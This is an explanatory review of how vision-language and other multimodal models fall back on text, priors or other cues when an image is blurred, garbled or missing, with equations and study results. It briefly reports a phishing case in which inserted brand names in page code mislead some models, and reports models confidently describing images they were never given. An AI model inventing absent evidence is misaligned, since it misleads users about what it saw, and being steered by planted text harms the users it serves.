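# Which cues AI models fall back on when their main evidence is degraded

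## What it means for a model to fall back on another cue

Many AI systems use several sources of information at once. A vision-language model takes both images and text, a self-driving car combines cameras with laser range-finders, and an assistant with search uses both the documents it retrieves and what it learned in training. Often one source provides most of the information the system needs. If that source is damaged or missing, the system usually still produces an output, but bases it on something else in the input or on what it learned beforehand.

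*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows vision-language models relying more on an object's name as its colour fades. Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs to clash with their usual colour, such as making a banana purple, then asked six models what colour the objects were. One version of the question named the object ("the banana inside the box") and the other did not ("the object inside the box"). On clean photographs, the models mostly reported the new colour, and naming the object lowered the probability of that answer by only 6 to 12% in five of the six models. Xie and Alanwar then removed the colour from the photographs in steps. By the fourth step, naming the object lowered the probability by 10 to 36% in the same five models.

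A channel, or modality, is one stream of input, such as text, an image, sound, a sensor reading or the reasoning that a language model writes down before it answers. The primary evidence is the channel that carries the information asked for and so should determine the answer. Here, that is the photograph. A cue is anything in the input or in the model's learned expectations that influences the answer, such as the purple pixels or the word "banana". The prior is the answer the model would give from the question and its training alone, which for a banana is presumably yellow.

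Evidence can degrade in three ways. A channel can be corrupted, meaning that it is noisy but still present, like a faded photograph. It can be missing, for example because a camera has failed or nobody attached the file. Or it can be controlled by an opponent, who chooses its content or whether it appears at all. A model that copes with one of these may not cope with the others. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) points out that a model may handle an absent channel well and still fail when the same channel carries contradictory content. Noise also tends to be visible, whereas an opponent's forgery can show no sign of damage.

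### The ideal rule

Falling back on a second source is often the right thing to do. Ernst (2006) gives two advantages of redundant information in perception: one estimate can substitute for another that is unavailable or degraded, and an estimate built from both can be more reliable than either. How much each source should count has an exact answer under simple assumptions. Suppose that several sources estimate the same quantity, that their errors are independent and normally distributed, and that no value of the quantity was likelier than any other beforehand. The combined estimate with the smallest variance is then a weighted average, with weights

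w_i = (1/σ_i²) / Σ_j (1/σ_j²)

where σ_i is the standard deviation of source i's errors. The variance of the combined estimate is 1 / Σ_j (1/σ_j²), which is lower than that of any single source.

Ernst and Banks (2002) tested whether people follow this rule. Their subjects judged the height of a raised ridge that they could see, feel or both. Ernst and Banks used the single-sense trials to measure how precise each sense was and predict how much weight it should get. The smallest height difference people could reliably detect was about 8.5% of the ridge's height by touch, 4% by sight on a clean display and 20% by sight on the noisiest display. When people used both senses, they gave vision less weight as the visual noise rose, and the weights were close to those predicted. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so people must have reset the weights within each one-second presentation.

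A model that has to locate a mark on a line from 0 to 1 might get an estimate of 0.60 from an image, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.50 from an accompanying sentence, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If it weights each estimate in proportion to its inverse variance (400 for the image and 100 for the sentence), the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the combined estimate is 0.58. If blurring raises the image's standard deviation to 0.20, its inverse variance drops to 25, the weights reverse to 0.2 and 0.8, and the combined estimate moves to 0.52. With still more blur, the image's weight approaches zero and the combined estimate approaches 0.50, the same value the rule gives when the image is missing.

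The weighting rule is less suitable when an opponent controls one of the sources. The standard deviation measures random error, not deception, so a sharp but false image would still get the full weight of 0.8. A large disagreement between the sources is a warning sign. If the image gave 0.60 and the sentence 0.10, the rule would return 0.50, which neither source supports, when it is more likely that one of them is wrong. Ernst and Banks never let their two heights differ by more than 11%, and they suggested that with bigger conflicts the nervous system might discount the discrepant source instead of averaging it in.

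Many questions ask for a choice between two answers and not for a number. The same reasoning then works with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of answers A and B. If the channels x₁ and x₂ are independent once the answer is fixed,

log [P(A|x₁,x₂) / P(B|x₁,x₂)] = log [P(A)/P(B)] + log [P(x₁|A)/P(x₁|B)] + log [P(x₂|A)/P(x₂|B)]

The first term on the right is the prior, and each further term is the evidence from one channel. To derive the equation, we write Bayes' theorem for each answer, divide one by the other so that the shared denominator cancels, and take logarithms. *Mouse frontal cortex mediates additive multisensory decisions* sets out this proof for sight and sound. As Yuille and Kersten (2026) explain in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, the weighted average is a special case of this Bayesian scheme. It holds only for independent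 cues with normally distributed errors. A caption and a photograph are not independent if software generated the caption from the photograph. The caption then repeats the photograph's errors, and adding the two terms counts the same evidence twice.

*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) uses the example of a question about the colour of the sky, where a photograph shows a blue sky and a passage describes it as grey. To use invented numbers, suppose the prior favours blue by 3 to 1, the photograph favours blue by 20 to 1 and the passage favours grey by 10 to 1. In natural logarithms, that is 1.1 + 3.0 − 2.3 = 1.8 in favour of blue, or odds of 6 to 1. If the photograph is blurred until it favours neither colour, the sum drops to −1.2, and grey becomes the better answer, with a probability of 0.77. If the passage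 is scrambled too, only the prior remains, and the answer returns to blue with a probability of 0.75, even though nothing in the input supports it.

Barua and colleagues also multiply each channel's evidence by a separate weight, because a model may follow the text for two reasons. The passage may be more informative, or the model may give text more weight than it deserves.

### Departures from the rule, and abstention

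A system can depart from the ideal in several ways. It can ignore the change in reliability and keep answering 0.58 after the image has blurred. It can switch entirely from one source to the other, answering 0.60 when the image is sharp and 0.50 when it is blurred, so that the weaker source never contributes. Switching is hard to distinguish from blending when answers are averaged. In Xie and Alanwar's test of the rule, between 39 and 78% of answers copied the text exactly, so an average weight of 0.3 on the image often meant that a model copied the text on most trials and used the image on the others. A system can also invent the lost evidence and report a position, or a whole scene, as if it had seen it clearly. A confident description of an image that the model was never given is called a mirage.

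Abstention means declining to answer, or reporting that the evidence is missing. The ideal rule doesn't require abstention, since it always yields a best estimate, but it also gives the uncertainty of that estimate, which can be a reason to abstain. In the example of the mark on the line, the standard deviation of the combined estimate roughly doubles, from 0.045 to 0.089, when the image blurs, and a user who needs the position to within 0.05 would want to know that. In the sky example, the answer "blue" doesn't show whether it came from a sharp photograph or from the prior alone.

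Declining to answer can also be a mistake. Al Nazi and colleagues started with video, sound and text that all depicted the same thing, then replaced some or all of them with material about something else. Human annotators judged that declining was right in about 98% of cases when all three were replaced, but in at most 4% when one was left unchanged.

### Why training need not produce the rule

Training adjusts a network to reduce its error, or loss, on a set of examples. If every channel is clean in those examples, a network that uses only one may reach as low a loss as a network that weighs them all, and learning to use the others would then not reduce its loss further.

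Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved that a network trained on two useful channels can fail to learn properly from both. In their model, each channel passes through its own small encoder, and the network combines the outputs (a step called fusion) by adding them before it picks a class. Each channel is enough on its own for most examples, but its signal is too weak in a small share of them. Joint training brings the training error to zero but, for any given class, typically leaves one of the two encoders close to its random starting point, so the channels don't reliably cover for each other's weak cases. The finished network does no better on new data than the better of two networks trained on one channel each, which accounts for a puzzle practitioners had already encountered.

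A small early advantage compounds during training. The weights start out random, so for each class one encoder happens to align slightly better with the feature it needs to detect. Each encoder's alignment then grows at a rate proportional to the square, or a higher power, of its current value. With the square, if two encoders start at 0.011 and 0.010, the second has reached only about 0.1 when the first reaches 1.0. The loss then falls quickly, and so does the error that might have trained the second encoder. A channel with a stronger signal is more likely to get ahead, but even a much weaker one sometimes does so by chance.

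Xie and Alanwar give a simpler account, in which the network learns the pathway that reduces the loss first and does not learn the other. This account leaves out the role of luck, but it applies better to large models, which start from pretrained parts rather than random weights. The theorem covers only one-layer encoders and stylised data, but Xie and Alanwar also ran an experiment with OpenVLA, a modern model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations in which a coloured square in the corner of every camera frame identified the task. The square was as good a guide as the instruction, but the model hardly learned it. When they made the instruction unreadable, the robot completed the task indicated by the square in 7 to 8% of episodes, compared with 3 to 6% for a model trained without squares. OpenVLA could already use instructions,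 so learning the square would not have reduced the loss further. A model cannot fall back on a cue that it did not learn to use in training, however much information the cue carries.

The usual countermeasure is modality dropout, which blanks a channel at random during training so the model learns to work without it. While one channel is blank, the model can reduce its loss only by using the others.

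### Measuring reliance

A model's reliance on a channel is how much its answer changes when an experimenter changes or removes that channel. Removing the channel is the most direct test. *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* (2026) compares the probabilities a model assigns to each word of its answer with and without the channel, then adds any increase in the loss on the correct answer. This measure detects changes that accuracy would miss, because a model can keep answering correctly after it has stopped using the image.

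The measured effect of removing a channel depends on what replaces it. *Malformer* (2026) describes a malware detector that works from text, graph, audio and image versions of a program. Removing the image lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, and removing the audio lowered it by 4.1. But the experimenters removed the image by setting its branch of the network to zero, which imitates the dropout used in training, so the detector had in effect been trained for that test. A corrupted image might well have lowered accuracy more.

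Gaps that arise in practice pose a different problem because they are rarely random. For example, a hospital may order a scan only for patients whose blood test looks bad. *ICYM2I* (2025) warns that training and evaluating models on such data gives a biased estimate of how useful a channel would be under any other pattern of gaps.

Graded corruption damages the input in steps and tracks how the model's answer changes. This shows where a model switches from one cue to another, but comparisons between cues can mislead because there is no common unit for blur in an image and garbling in a sentence. The same problem arises when comparing shape and texture within a single image. An earlier study, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), found that convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, lost more accuracy when it suppressed shape than when it suppressed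 texture. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a drop in accuracy depends on both how much the model relies on a feature and how much useful information the damage destroyed. It estimates the information loss separately, from how far each kind of damage shrinks the separation between categories relative to the spread within them. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks it tested lost more accuracy from suppressing texture than from suppressing shape, the reverse of the earlier result. The matching is approximate because it relies on hand-built image features, and the study also distorted shape by a different method. Still, accuracy drops can't show which feature a model relies on more unless the damage is matched.

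In a cue conflict, two channels or two features support different answers, and the model's answer shows which one it followed. The best-known version gives one object's shape another object's surface texture. The test measures which cue a model prefers when the two disagree. Jiang and colleagues stress that this is a separate question from how much the model needs each cue on ordinary images. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes flaws in how the test is built. One cue is often clearer than the other. In an image of a keyboard covered with elephant skin, for example, the keyboard is hard to make out. The usual score is a ratio, so a model that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. The scoring also allows only a short list of answers. Convolutional networks named the right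 shape 20% of the time from that list, but 4% of the time when they could use any label. Al Nazi and colleagues addressed the imbalance between cues by first checking that people could recognise each object from its video, sound or text alone. People did so in 93 to 95% of cases for every channel.

Redundancy is a problem for all tests that change one channel at a time. Suppose a model scores 25% with no input, 80% with the image alone, 80% with the text alone and 85% with both. Removing either channel lowers the score by only 5 points, so both look dispensable. The Shapley value, from game theory, is a channel's average contribution over all combinations of the other channels. The image adds 55 points on its own and 5 points when the text is already present, so its Shapley value is 30. The text's value is also 30, and the two add up to the full 60-point improvement.

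Shapley values also depend on what replaces a removed channel, and on which quantity is divided among the channels. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) avoids accuracy because an accuracy-based measure would miss the image's contribution when a model uses the relevant part of the image but still answers wrongly. Al Nazi and colleagues do divide up accuracy, and in their benchmark the channels outside a combination are still present but contradictory. Their values therefore reflect resistance to conflict as much as use of information, and are not directly comparable with values from blanked inputs.

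Two differences in performance are useful when a channel is missing. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (Sui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares a model trained and tested on text and images, the same model tested on text alone, and another model trained only on text. The missing-modality gap is the first score minus the second, which is the performance a model trained on all channels loses when one is absent. Part of that loss is unavoidable, since the image may have held information that the text lacks. The gap to the text-only model, which is the third score minus the second, is the part that different training could have avoided. If the three scores were 90, 82 and 86, the missing-modality gap would be 8 points, and 4 of those would come from the first model having learned to depend on the image.

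Across 27 combinations of model design and dataset, Sui and colleagues found an average missing-modality gap of 4.74 points on the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses. The gap ranged from 0.08 to 20.29 points, and designs in which the channels interact more closely tended to lose more. In 26 of the 27 combinations, the full model scored highest when it had all its inputs, but without its images it scored lower than a model that had never seen an image.

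## Vision-language models weighing a blurred image against a garbled text

Vision-language models often receive text alongside an image, such as a caption, a report or the code of a web page, and the text may be wrong. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested how ten models handle such text. For each image and question, GPT-4o wrote one description that supported the correct answer and one that supported a wrong answer. A sentence before the description warned the model that the text might contain errors. When a model gave different answers from the image alone and the text alone, Deng and colleagues checked which answer it gave when it had both. Their text preference ratio is the number of answers that matched the text divided by the number that matched either source.

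With the wrong descriptions, seven of the ten models had a text preference ratio above 50% on VQAv2, a set of questions about everyday photographs. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an open model, had a ratio of 86%, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 29%. Deng and colleagues called this "blind faith in text" and suggested that it comes from training, because developers build these models on language models trained mostly on text. Using a larger language model lowered the ratio somewhat, to 68% in the 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text had a smaller effect, lowering its ratio from 16.8% to 14.2%.

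Other models in the same experiment mostly followed the image. Claude Sonnet had a ratio of 10% on the photographs and 3% on scanned documents, and GPT-4o had 27% and 18%. Qwen2-VL-7B followed the image on both sets but had a ratio of 70% on mathematical problems with figures. Barua and colleagues list later reports that models rely more on the image, and that preferences change with a model's design or the complexity of the question.

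How a model weighs text against images matters when an attacker controls the text. Deng and colleagues asked models to identify a website's brand from a screenshot and the page's HTML code, where a phishing site can insert another company's name. When such names were inserted, the accuracy of the open model Molmo-7B-D fell from 87% to 41%, while that of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet did not fall. These results don't show why some models resist. Those models may give little weight to text in general, or they may find the logo in the screenshot very easy to read.

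### An additive rule for conflicting evidence

Barua and colleagues separated the strength of the evidence from the weight a model gives it. They assembled 2,765 questions, each pairing an image with a passage that supports a different answer. For example, a scanned invoice shows the number 100001, but the passage gives it as 52479. The set includes 1,000 questions about documents and 1,000 about everyday photographs, both with misleading passages from Deng and colleagues. The other 765 are about real-world scenes from the RealworldQA benchmark, with new passages written by Gemini 3 Flash.

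The image had six levels of blur, from none to a radius of 32 pixels on pictures equivalent in size to about 525 by 525 pixels. The passage had six levels of noise, with random words replacing 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of its words. Combining these levels gave 36 versions of every question. The main experiments used four small open models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash.

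For each version, Barua and colleagues measured s_J, the log-odds of the text's answer against the image's answer when the model had both channels. A positive score favours the text. They measured the same log-odds with only the question (π₀, the prior), with the question and text (s_T), and with the question and image (s_V). Each single-channel score already includes the prior, so they subtracted it to get the evidence from that channel alone:

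e_T = s_T − π₀ and e_V = s_V − π₀

For independent channels, the log-odds form of Bayes' theorem is then s_J = e_T + e_V + π₀. With a separate weight for each channel, it becomes:

s_J = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀

The weights β_T and β_V are constant for a given model and dataset, while the evidence the model gets from the text, e_T, and from the image, e_V, varies with the question and the damage. Blur can therefore affect the prediction only by changing e_V. A ratio β_T/β_V above 1 means the model gives text more weight than equally strong visual evidence.

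They fitted the weights on the 11 conditions with at most one damaged channel, then predicted the scores for new questions in the 25 conditions with both channels damaged. The table compares the additive rule with four alternatives. R² is the share of the variation in the scores that a rule predicts.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, with one weight per channel | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
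| Follow the more confident channel | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Additive, with both weights fixed at 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Additive, plus an interaction between channels | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Additive, with a free weight on the prior and a constant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

A rule that follows only the more confident channel predicts the score badly, so the weaker channel must still affect it. The interaction term, which lets the influence of one channel depend on the strength of the other, adds almost nothing. Barua and colleagues also tried a random forest, a flexible statistical model that can represent sudden switches as well as sums. With the same three inputs and both models fitted on all 36 conditions, it improved R² by at most 0.015. However, the additive rule's fit for Gemma3 was 0.82 on documents but only 0.61 to 0.65 on the other two datasets. Qwen3.5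 also departed from Bayes' theorem, giving its prior only about half to two thirds of the required weight.

The weights also carried over to other kinds of damage. Barua and colleagues blacked out a growing share of the image's pixels and had a language model rewrite the passages to stay fluent but give less and less support for the answer. In one example, the first passage says that the brand name Rossignol is clearly visible on a skier's skis, a later one mentions only a well-known French brand, and the last describes the slope without any brand. The weights fitted on blurred images and garbled text predicted the new scores almost as well as weights fitted on the new damage, with R² differing by at most 0.021 for every model. This suggests that the weights describe more than how a model reacts to blur.

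The scores can differ from the answers the models give in ordinary use. When the models reasoned before picking one of the two answers, their choice matched the sign of the score in 75 to 82% of cases, excluding those where the choice depended on the order of the options.

### Weighting vision more heavily and still following the text

Qwen3.5-4B gives visual evidence more weight than textual evidence on all three datasets, but it usually follows the text on RealworldQA because the text evidence there is stronger. With undamaged inputs, the average passage in that dataset provides 4.77 units of log-odds for the text's answer, and the average image provides 1.65 for its own. The fitted weights, 0.48 for text and 0.71 for vision, reduce these to 2.27 and 1.17. The average prior adds 0.10 on the image's side, which leaves a total of 1.0 in favour of the text, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. With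 both weights at 1, the total would be 3.0 and the odds about 20 to 1.

On the scanned documents, the same model gets 4.36 units from the average passage and 3.03 from the average image. After weighting, the text contributes 2.36 and the image 2.48, and the model slightly favours the image. A blur of just 2 pixels makes it favour the text instead, probably because the answers depend on small print.

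On undamaged inputs, the average evidence from text was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as that from images across all models and datasets. The passages state an answer outright, while the model has to find it in the image. The models gave the intended answer on 92 to 96% of questions when they had only the text, and on 69 to 91% when they had only the image. They did not all give more weight to text than to images. The ratio of text weight to image weight (β_T/β_V) was 0.56 to 0.68 for Qwen3.5 and GLM, 0.96 to 1.27 for Gemma3 and 1.06 to 1.45 for Qwen2.5.

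Barua and colleagues conclude that much of the "blind faith in text" reflects stronger textual evidence. This is plausible because the descriptions in the earlier test had to be sufficient for answering without the image. But Barua and colleagues did not fit their rule to the LLaVA-NeXT models, which showed some of the highest text preference. Those models may also have a real bias toward text. Qwen2.5-VL-3B did have such a bias, at least on photographs.

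In these fits, both weights were below 1 for every model and dataset, so each channel moved the score less when combined with the other than it did alone. Part of this reduction may be an artefact, because noise in the measured evidence tends to shrink fitted weights. When Barua and colleagues fitted the rule to averages over many questions, the weights were closer to 1.

### Estimating a position on a ruler

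Xie and Alanwar asked models for a number instead of a choice between two answers. Their image showed a red mark on a ruled line from 0 to 1, and the mark became wider and noisier over six levels. A sentence gave the mark's position, either exactly or as an interval up to 0.5 wide. In the conflict trials, the mark's position in the image differed from the centre of the interval by 0.05 or 0.10. They used each model's errors with one source alone to calculate the ideal weight on the image, as Ernst and Banks had done for people. They then compared the actual weight with the ideal weight across the 36 combinations of image and sentence. The slope of actual against ideal weight would be 1 if a model adjusted fully to changes in reliability, and 0 if it did not adjust at all.

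All six models gave the image more weight when it was relatively more reliable, but none adjusted as much as an ideal observer would. On a scale where a slope of 1 means full adjustment, the slopes were 0.82 for Qwen3-VL-32B, 0.69 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 0.43 for Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.35 for InternVL3.5-8B, 0.25 for Idefics3-8B and 0.11 for Phi-4-multimodal. This comparison assumes that when the text gives an interval, such as "between 0.4 and 0.6", every position inside it is equally likely and every position outside it is impossible. If the ideal observer instead treats the text as a normally distributed estimate, the slopes range from 0.23 to 0.99. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-32B both reach 0.99, so whether the best models fall short of the ideal depends on how the interval is interpreted.

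The models copied the text in 39 to 78% of their answers, giving the exact midpoint of its interval. That is close to the best answer when the image is nearly useless, but the ideal observer would have given the image an average weight of 0.15 to 0.54, so copying should have been much rarer.

The models also handled extreme cases badly. Without the ruler, the image gave only a rough idea of the mark's position, and five models almost ignored it, giving it average weights of 0.00 to 0.07 where the ideal was 0.02 to 0.20. When the image was clean and the sentence gave the exact position, Qwen3-VL-32B put 0.70 of the weight on the image, though the sentence alone was enough.

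### Recoloured objects and the prior

In the experiment with recoloured objects, such as the purple banana, the competing cue was the model's own expectation of the object's usual colour. As the colour in the image faded, naming the object in the question lowered the probability of the correct colour by a growing percentage in five of six models. The drop in percentage points hardly changed, at 4 to 9 points on clean photographs and 2 to 9 points at intermediate levels of fading. The percentage drop grew because the models became less likely to report the correct colour even when the question did not name the object.

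The additive rule would produce this pattern even if the prior's strength stayed constant. As an invented example, suppose the word "banana" multiplies the odds of answering "purple" by 0.7, which subtracts a fixed amount from the log-odds. If the model would otherwise say "purple" with a probability of 0.75, the word lowers it to 0.68. If fading has reduced the probability to 0.30, the word lowers it to 0.23. The drop is 7 points both times, but that is 10% of the original probability in the first case and 23% in the second. The relative effect grows because the image provides weaker evidence for "purple", so the model doesn't need to give its prior more weight as the image gets worse.

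Xie and Alanwar tried to test a Bayesian prediction directly, but the test failed a check on objects with no usual colour, such as cars and cups. The prior should not matter for these objects, yet the prediction was off by up to 32 percentage points, so the method evidently did not measure the visual evidence well. The same objects were still a useful control for the main result. Naming them either made no difference or slightly raised the probability of the correct colour, so the drop in that probability for bananas came from their expected colour rather than from the presence of a noun.

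### Blending and switching

The studies by Barua and colleagues and by Xie and Alanwar both found that a damaged channel loses influence, but their results seem to differ on how. Barua and colleagues' additive rule describes a blend of both channels, while the copied midpoints in Xie and Alanwar's study suggest that a model often uses one channel and ignores the other. Averaging answers can make such switching look like blending, but Barua and colleagues predicted the score for each question separately, so averaging cannot explain their result.

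A more likely explanation is that the two studies measured different stages of answering. The score s_J compares the probabilities of two answers before the model gives either one. A score of 1.0 for the text may reflect evidence from both channels, but a model that always gives its most probable answer will then give the text's answer every time. Xie and Alanwar ran their models this way and recorded only the final number. A model could therefore blend the evidence internally and still switch between sources in its output. This remains a conjecture because neither study measured both the probabilities and the final answers on the ruler, where an intermediate answer is possible.

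The size of the biases can also be compared. If both cues have normally distributed errors, multiplying a channel's evidence by a weight has the same effect as multiplying its inverse variance. If w* is the ideal weight on the image and k is the ratio β_V/β_T, the additive rule predicts an actual weight of

w = k w* / (k w* + 1 − w*)

A model that weights text twice as heavily as vision has k = 0.5. Ideal image weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 then become 0.11, 0.33 and 0.67. The image gets too little weight throughout, but the slope of actual against ideal weight is still about 0.93. With text weighted ten times as heavily, the slope would be about 0.44. The largest text bias in any of Barua and colleagues' fits was 1.56 to 1. Under the same assumption, that is far too small to explain the slopes of 0.30 for Idefics3-8B and 0.23 for Phi-4-multimodal. Those models seem to have an additional problem,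 such as copying the text regardless of how clear the image is.

Both studies tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and their results for it are consistent. Barua and colleagues tested it as one of their larger models and found nearly equal weights, with ratios of 0.97 to 1.03. On the ruler task, its slope was 0.99, assuming normal errors.

### Differences between tasks

Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, introduced BayesBench, a benchmark that tests nine models on estimating quantities. Three of its tasks use both text and images: locating a mark on a line, judging the ratio of two lines' lengths, and estimating the straight-line distance between the ends of a path through a maze. The text is a drawing made of typed characters in the first two tasks and a written description in the maze task. Most models were more accurate with text on the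 first two tasks and with images on the maze, where the description is long and complicated. Ma and colleagues blurred only the images. In the line-ratio task, many models gave the image less weight when it was blurred, as the ideal rule requires.

GPT-5 Mini gave too much weight to the image rather than to the text. On the maze task, its error was 0.01 with text and 0.2 with the image, where 1 is the error of always guessing the middle of the range. If these errors are treated as standard deviations, the ideal weight on the image is 0.01² / (0.01² + 0.2²), or about 0.25%. Yet when the model had both, the image still affected its answers and made them less accurate than they would have been with the text alone.

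Llama-4 Maverick did better with both the image and the text than the best weighted average of its answers from each alone. This is possible because a model that sees both inputs can combine them nonlinearly. A random forest predicted Llama-4 Maverick's combined answers from its separate ones more accurately than any weighted average did, which suggests that the model combines the inputs this way. The additive rule therefore may not extend to every model and every kind of estimate.

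*Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026) tested whether models react more to damage in the image or in the text, and found that it depends on the task. In the arithmetic test, the image showed one word problem and the text contained another. In the chart test, a chart and a written report supported different answers to the same question. Each test damaged one source and left the other clean. At the heaviest level of damage, the image was blurred, noisy and low in contrast, and the text had about 35% of its characters deleted or replaced.

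The arithmetic test used problems from two collections, GSM8K and SVAMP. On GSM8K, heavy damage to the text moved Idefics3-8B's score 4.84 units towards the image's answer, while heavy damage to the image moved it 0.75 units towards the text's. On the charts, damage to the report moved its score by 4.48 units and damage to the chart by 7.38. Five of the six open models reacted more strongly to text damage in both arithmetic collections, but all six reacted more strongly to image damage on the charts. The exception in arithmetic was again Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reacted about equally to both on GSM8K and more strongly to image damage on SVAMP.

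The reversal remained after Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for the possibility that the damage destroyed more information in the charts, using how much each kind of damage lowered a model's accuracy with that source alone. It also remained when they replaced each chart with a picture of a table holding the same numbers, so bars and axes were not the cause. Two recent commercial models behaved similarly in their written answers. GPT-5.6-Luna reacted more to text damage in arithmetic and more to image damage on charts. Gemini-3.5-Flash, which they tested only on charts, also reacted more to image damage. These results make it less likely that the reversal is specific to small open models.

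The additive rule suggests that the reversal happens because damage can only remove influence a channel already had. On GSM8K, blurring the image moved LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score by just 0.02 units, so the image had probably contributed very little even when it was clean. On the charts, GPT-5.6-Luna already followed the chart almost every time, so garbling the report could hardly make it follow the chart more often. But Ghosh and colleagues did not measure each channel's evidence in log-odds, so their data can't separate the strength of the evidence from the weight the model gives it.

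The two tests also differ because the chart and the report are conflicting evidence about one answer, while the arithmetic test presents two separate problems and the model has to choose which to solve. It may favor the problem it receives as ordinary text for reasons unrelated to reliability. The score on these multi-step problems reflects the model's preference before it does any working. The score and the written answer favored the same source in 75% of cases.

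### Failing to perceive the image and overruling it

A model that calls a blue banana yellow may have failed to detect the blue, or it may have detected it and still answered with the colour bananas usually are. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) investigated which happens in ten models, using 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours. At each of a model's successive processing layers, they converted its internal state into scores for words such as "blue" and "yellow", as if it had to answer at that point. On average, the colour in the image began to score higher than the expected colour between 36 and 71% of the way through the layers, depending on the model. At the last layer, it scored higher for 58 to 96% of the pictures.

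They then compared the models' internal states for a blue banana and an ordinary one, at a layer before the usual overtaking point. If the models had failed to detect the colour, the two states should differ less when the answer was "yellow". In most models, the difference was about the same whichever answer followed. Only the smaller version of LLaVA-v1.5 showed a clear gap in the expected direction, with a difference 20% larger when its answer followed the image. Simple classifiers could also read the colour from an early layer about equally well in both cases. The colour information was therefore usually present when the model gave the wrong answer.

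Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also report that the gap between the two words' scores at the last layer predicted whether a model followed the image, with a correlation of 0.85. The correlation for the strength of the encoded colour was 0.20. The first result is expected, because the last-layer scores largely determine the answer. The second is more informative because it suggests that encoding the colour more strongly does little to make the model choose it.

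To test causation, the researchers replaced the internal states at one layer with those from the ordinary picture. This changed 60 to 84% of the answers from the colour in the image to the expected colour. Replacing only the states at the image positions had nearly the same effect in most models, while replacing those at the text positions had almost none. The result confirms that the models use the stored visual information. It doesn't explain why they sometimes answer with the expected colour when the image shows another, because the procedure amounts to swapping the blue banana for a yellow one partway through.

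All of these pictures were sharp, and they conflicted with the model's prior rather than with a written passage. Blur is different because it destroys information before the model receives it. When a model has both an image and text, the measurements by Barua and colleagues can distinguish a failure to perceive the image from reliance on the text. If the model gives the image's answer from the image alone but the text's answer when it has both, it perceived the image's content but followed the text. If it already fails with the image alone, the cause is its perception or the picture itself. On undamaged inputs, the image alone failed to favour the intended answer on 9 to 31% of questions, so perception failures and ambiguous pictures are common enough to matter even without blur.

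The ruler experiment shows that a model can both read an image inaccurately and combine it poorly with text. Idefics3-8B and Phi-4-multimodal read the ruler least accurately and also fell furthest below the ideal slope. Xie and Alanwar calculated that slope from each model's own errors, so it already accounts for inaccurate readings. The shortfall must come from how these models combine the image with the text.

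Two methods can help a model use visual information it already has, but neither can recover what a 32-pixel blur has removed. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues shifted the models' internal states towards the visual answer in early layers, without retraining. This raised the share of answers that followed the image by at most 3.8 percentage points, and in some set-ups it made performance worse. Deng and colleagues reduced text bias by training models further on examples with added text, even with limited data. Under heavy blur, a model is in much the same position as if it had no image, so making it rely more on the image would only add noise to its answer.

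## Vision-language models asked about an image that is not there

An image can go missing when an upload fails or software drops the attachment before it reaches the model. The model still receives the question, and the wording may be enough to suggest an answer. The model should report that the image is missing. If it answers anyway, the answer can only reflect the model's prior expectations.

The wording of a question alone has long been a good guide to its answer in visual question answering (VQA) datasets. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025) recount in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum* that models could score well on the original VQA dataset (2015) by giving the most common answer to each type of question. VQAv2 (2017) therefore paired each question with two images that lead to different answers. VQA-CP (2018) used a different mix of answers in the test set than in the training set, which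 penalised models that had only learned which answers usually go with which wording.

Newer benchmarks still have this weakness. Madaan and colleagues tested an ensemble of three open models on 23 multiple-choice benchmarks and swapped each image for a random one. The ensemble still scored 26 points above chance on GQA (a test of visual reasoning), 17.5 points above on ScienceQA and 11 points above on MMMU's college-level questions. Only four benchmarks required the image and the question together. Two of these, POPE and MME, ask yes-or-no questions with opposite answers about the same image, so a model that ignores the image gets one of each pair wrong.

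### Confident descriptions of absent images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the image altogether. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, licence plates and circuit diagrams. They sent each question as plain text, usually without any hint that an image was missing. GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither.

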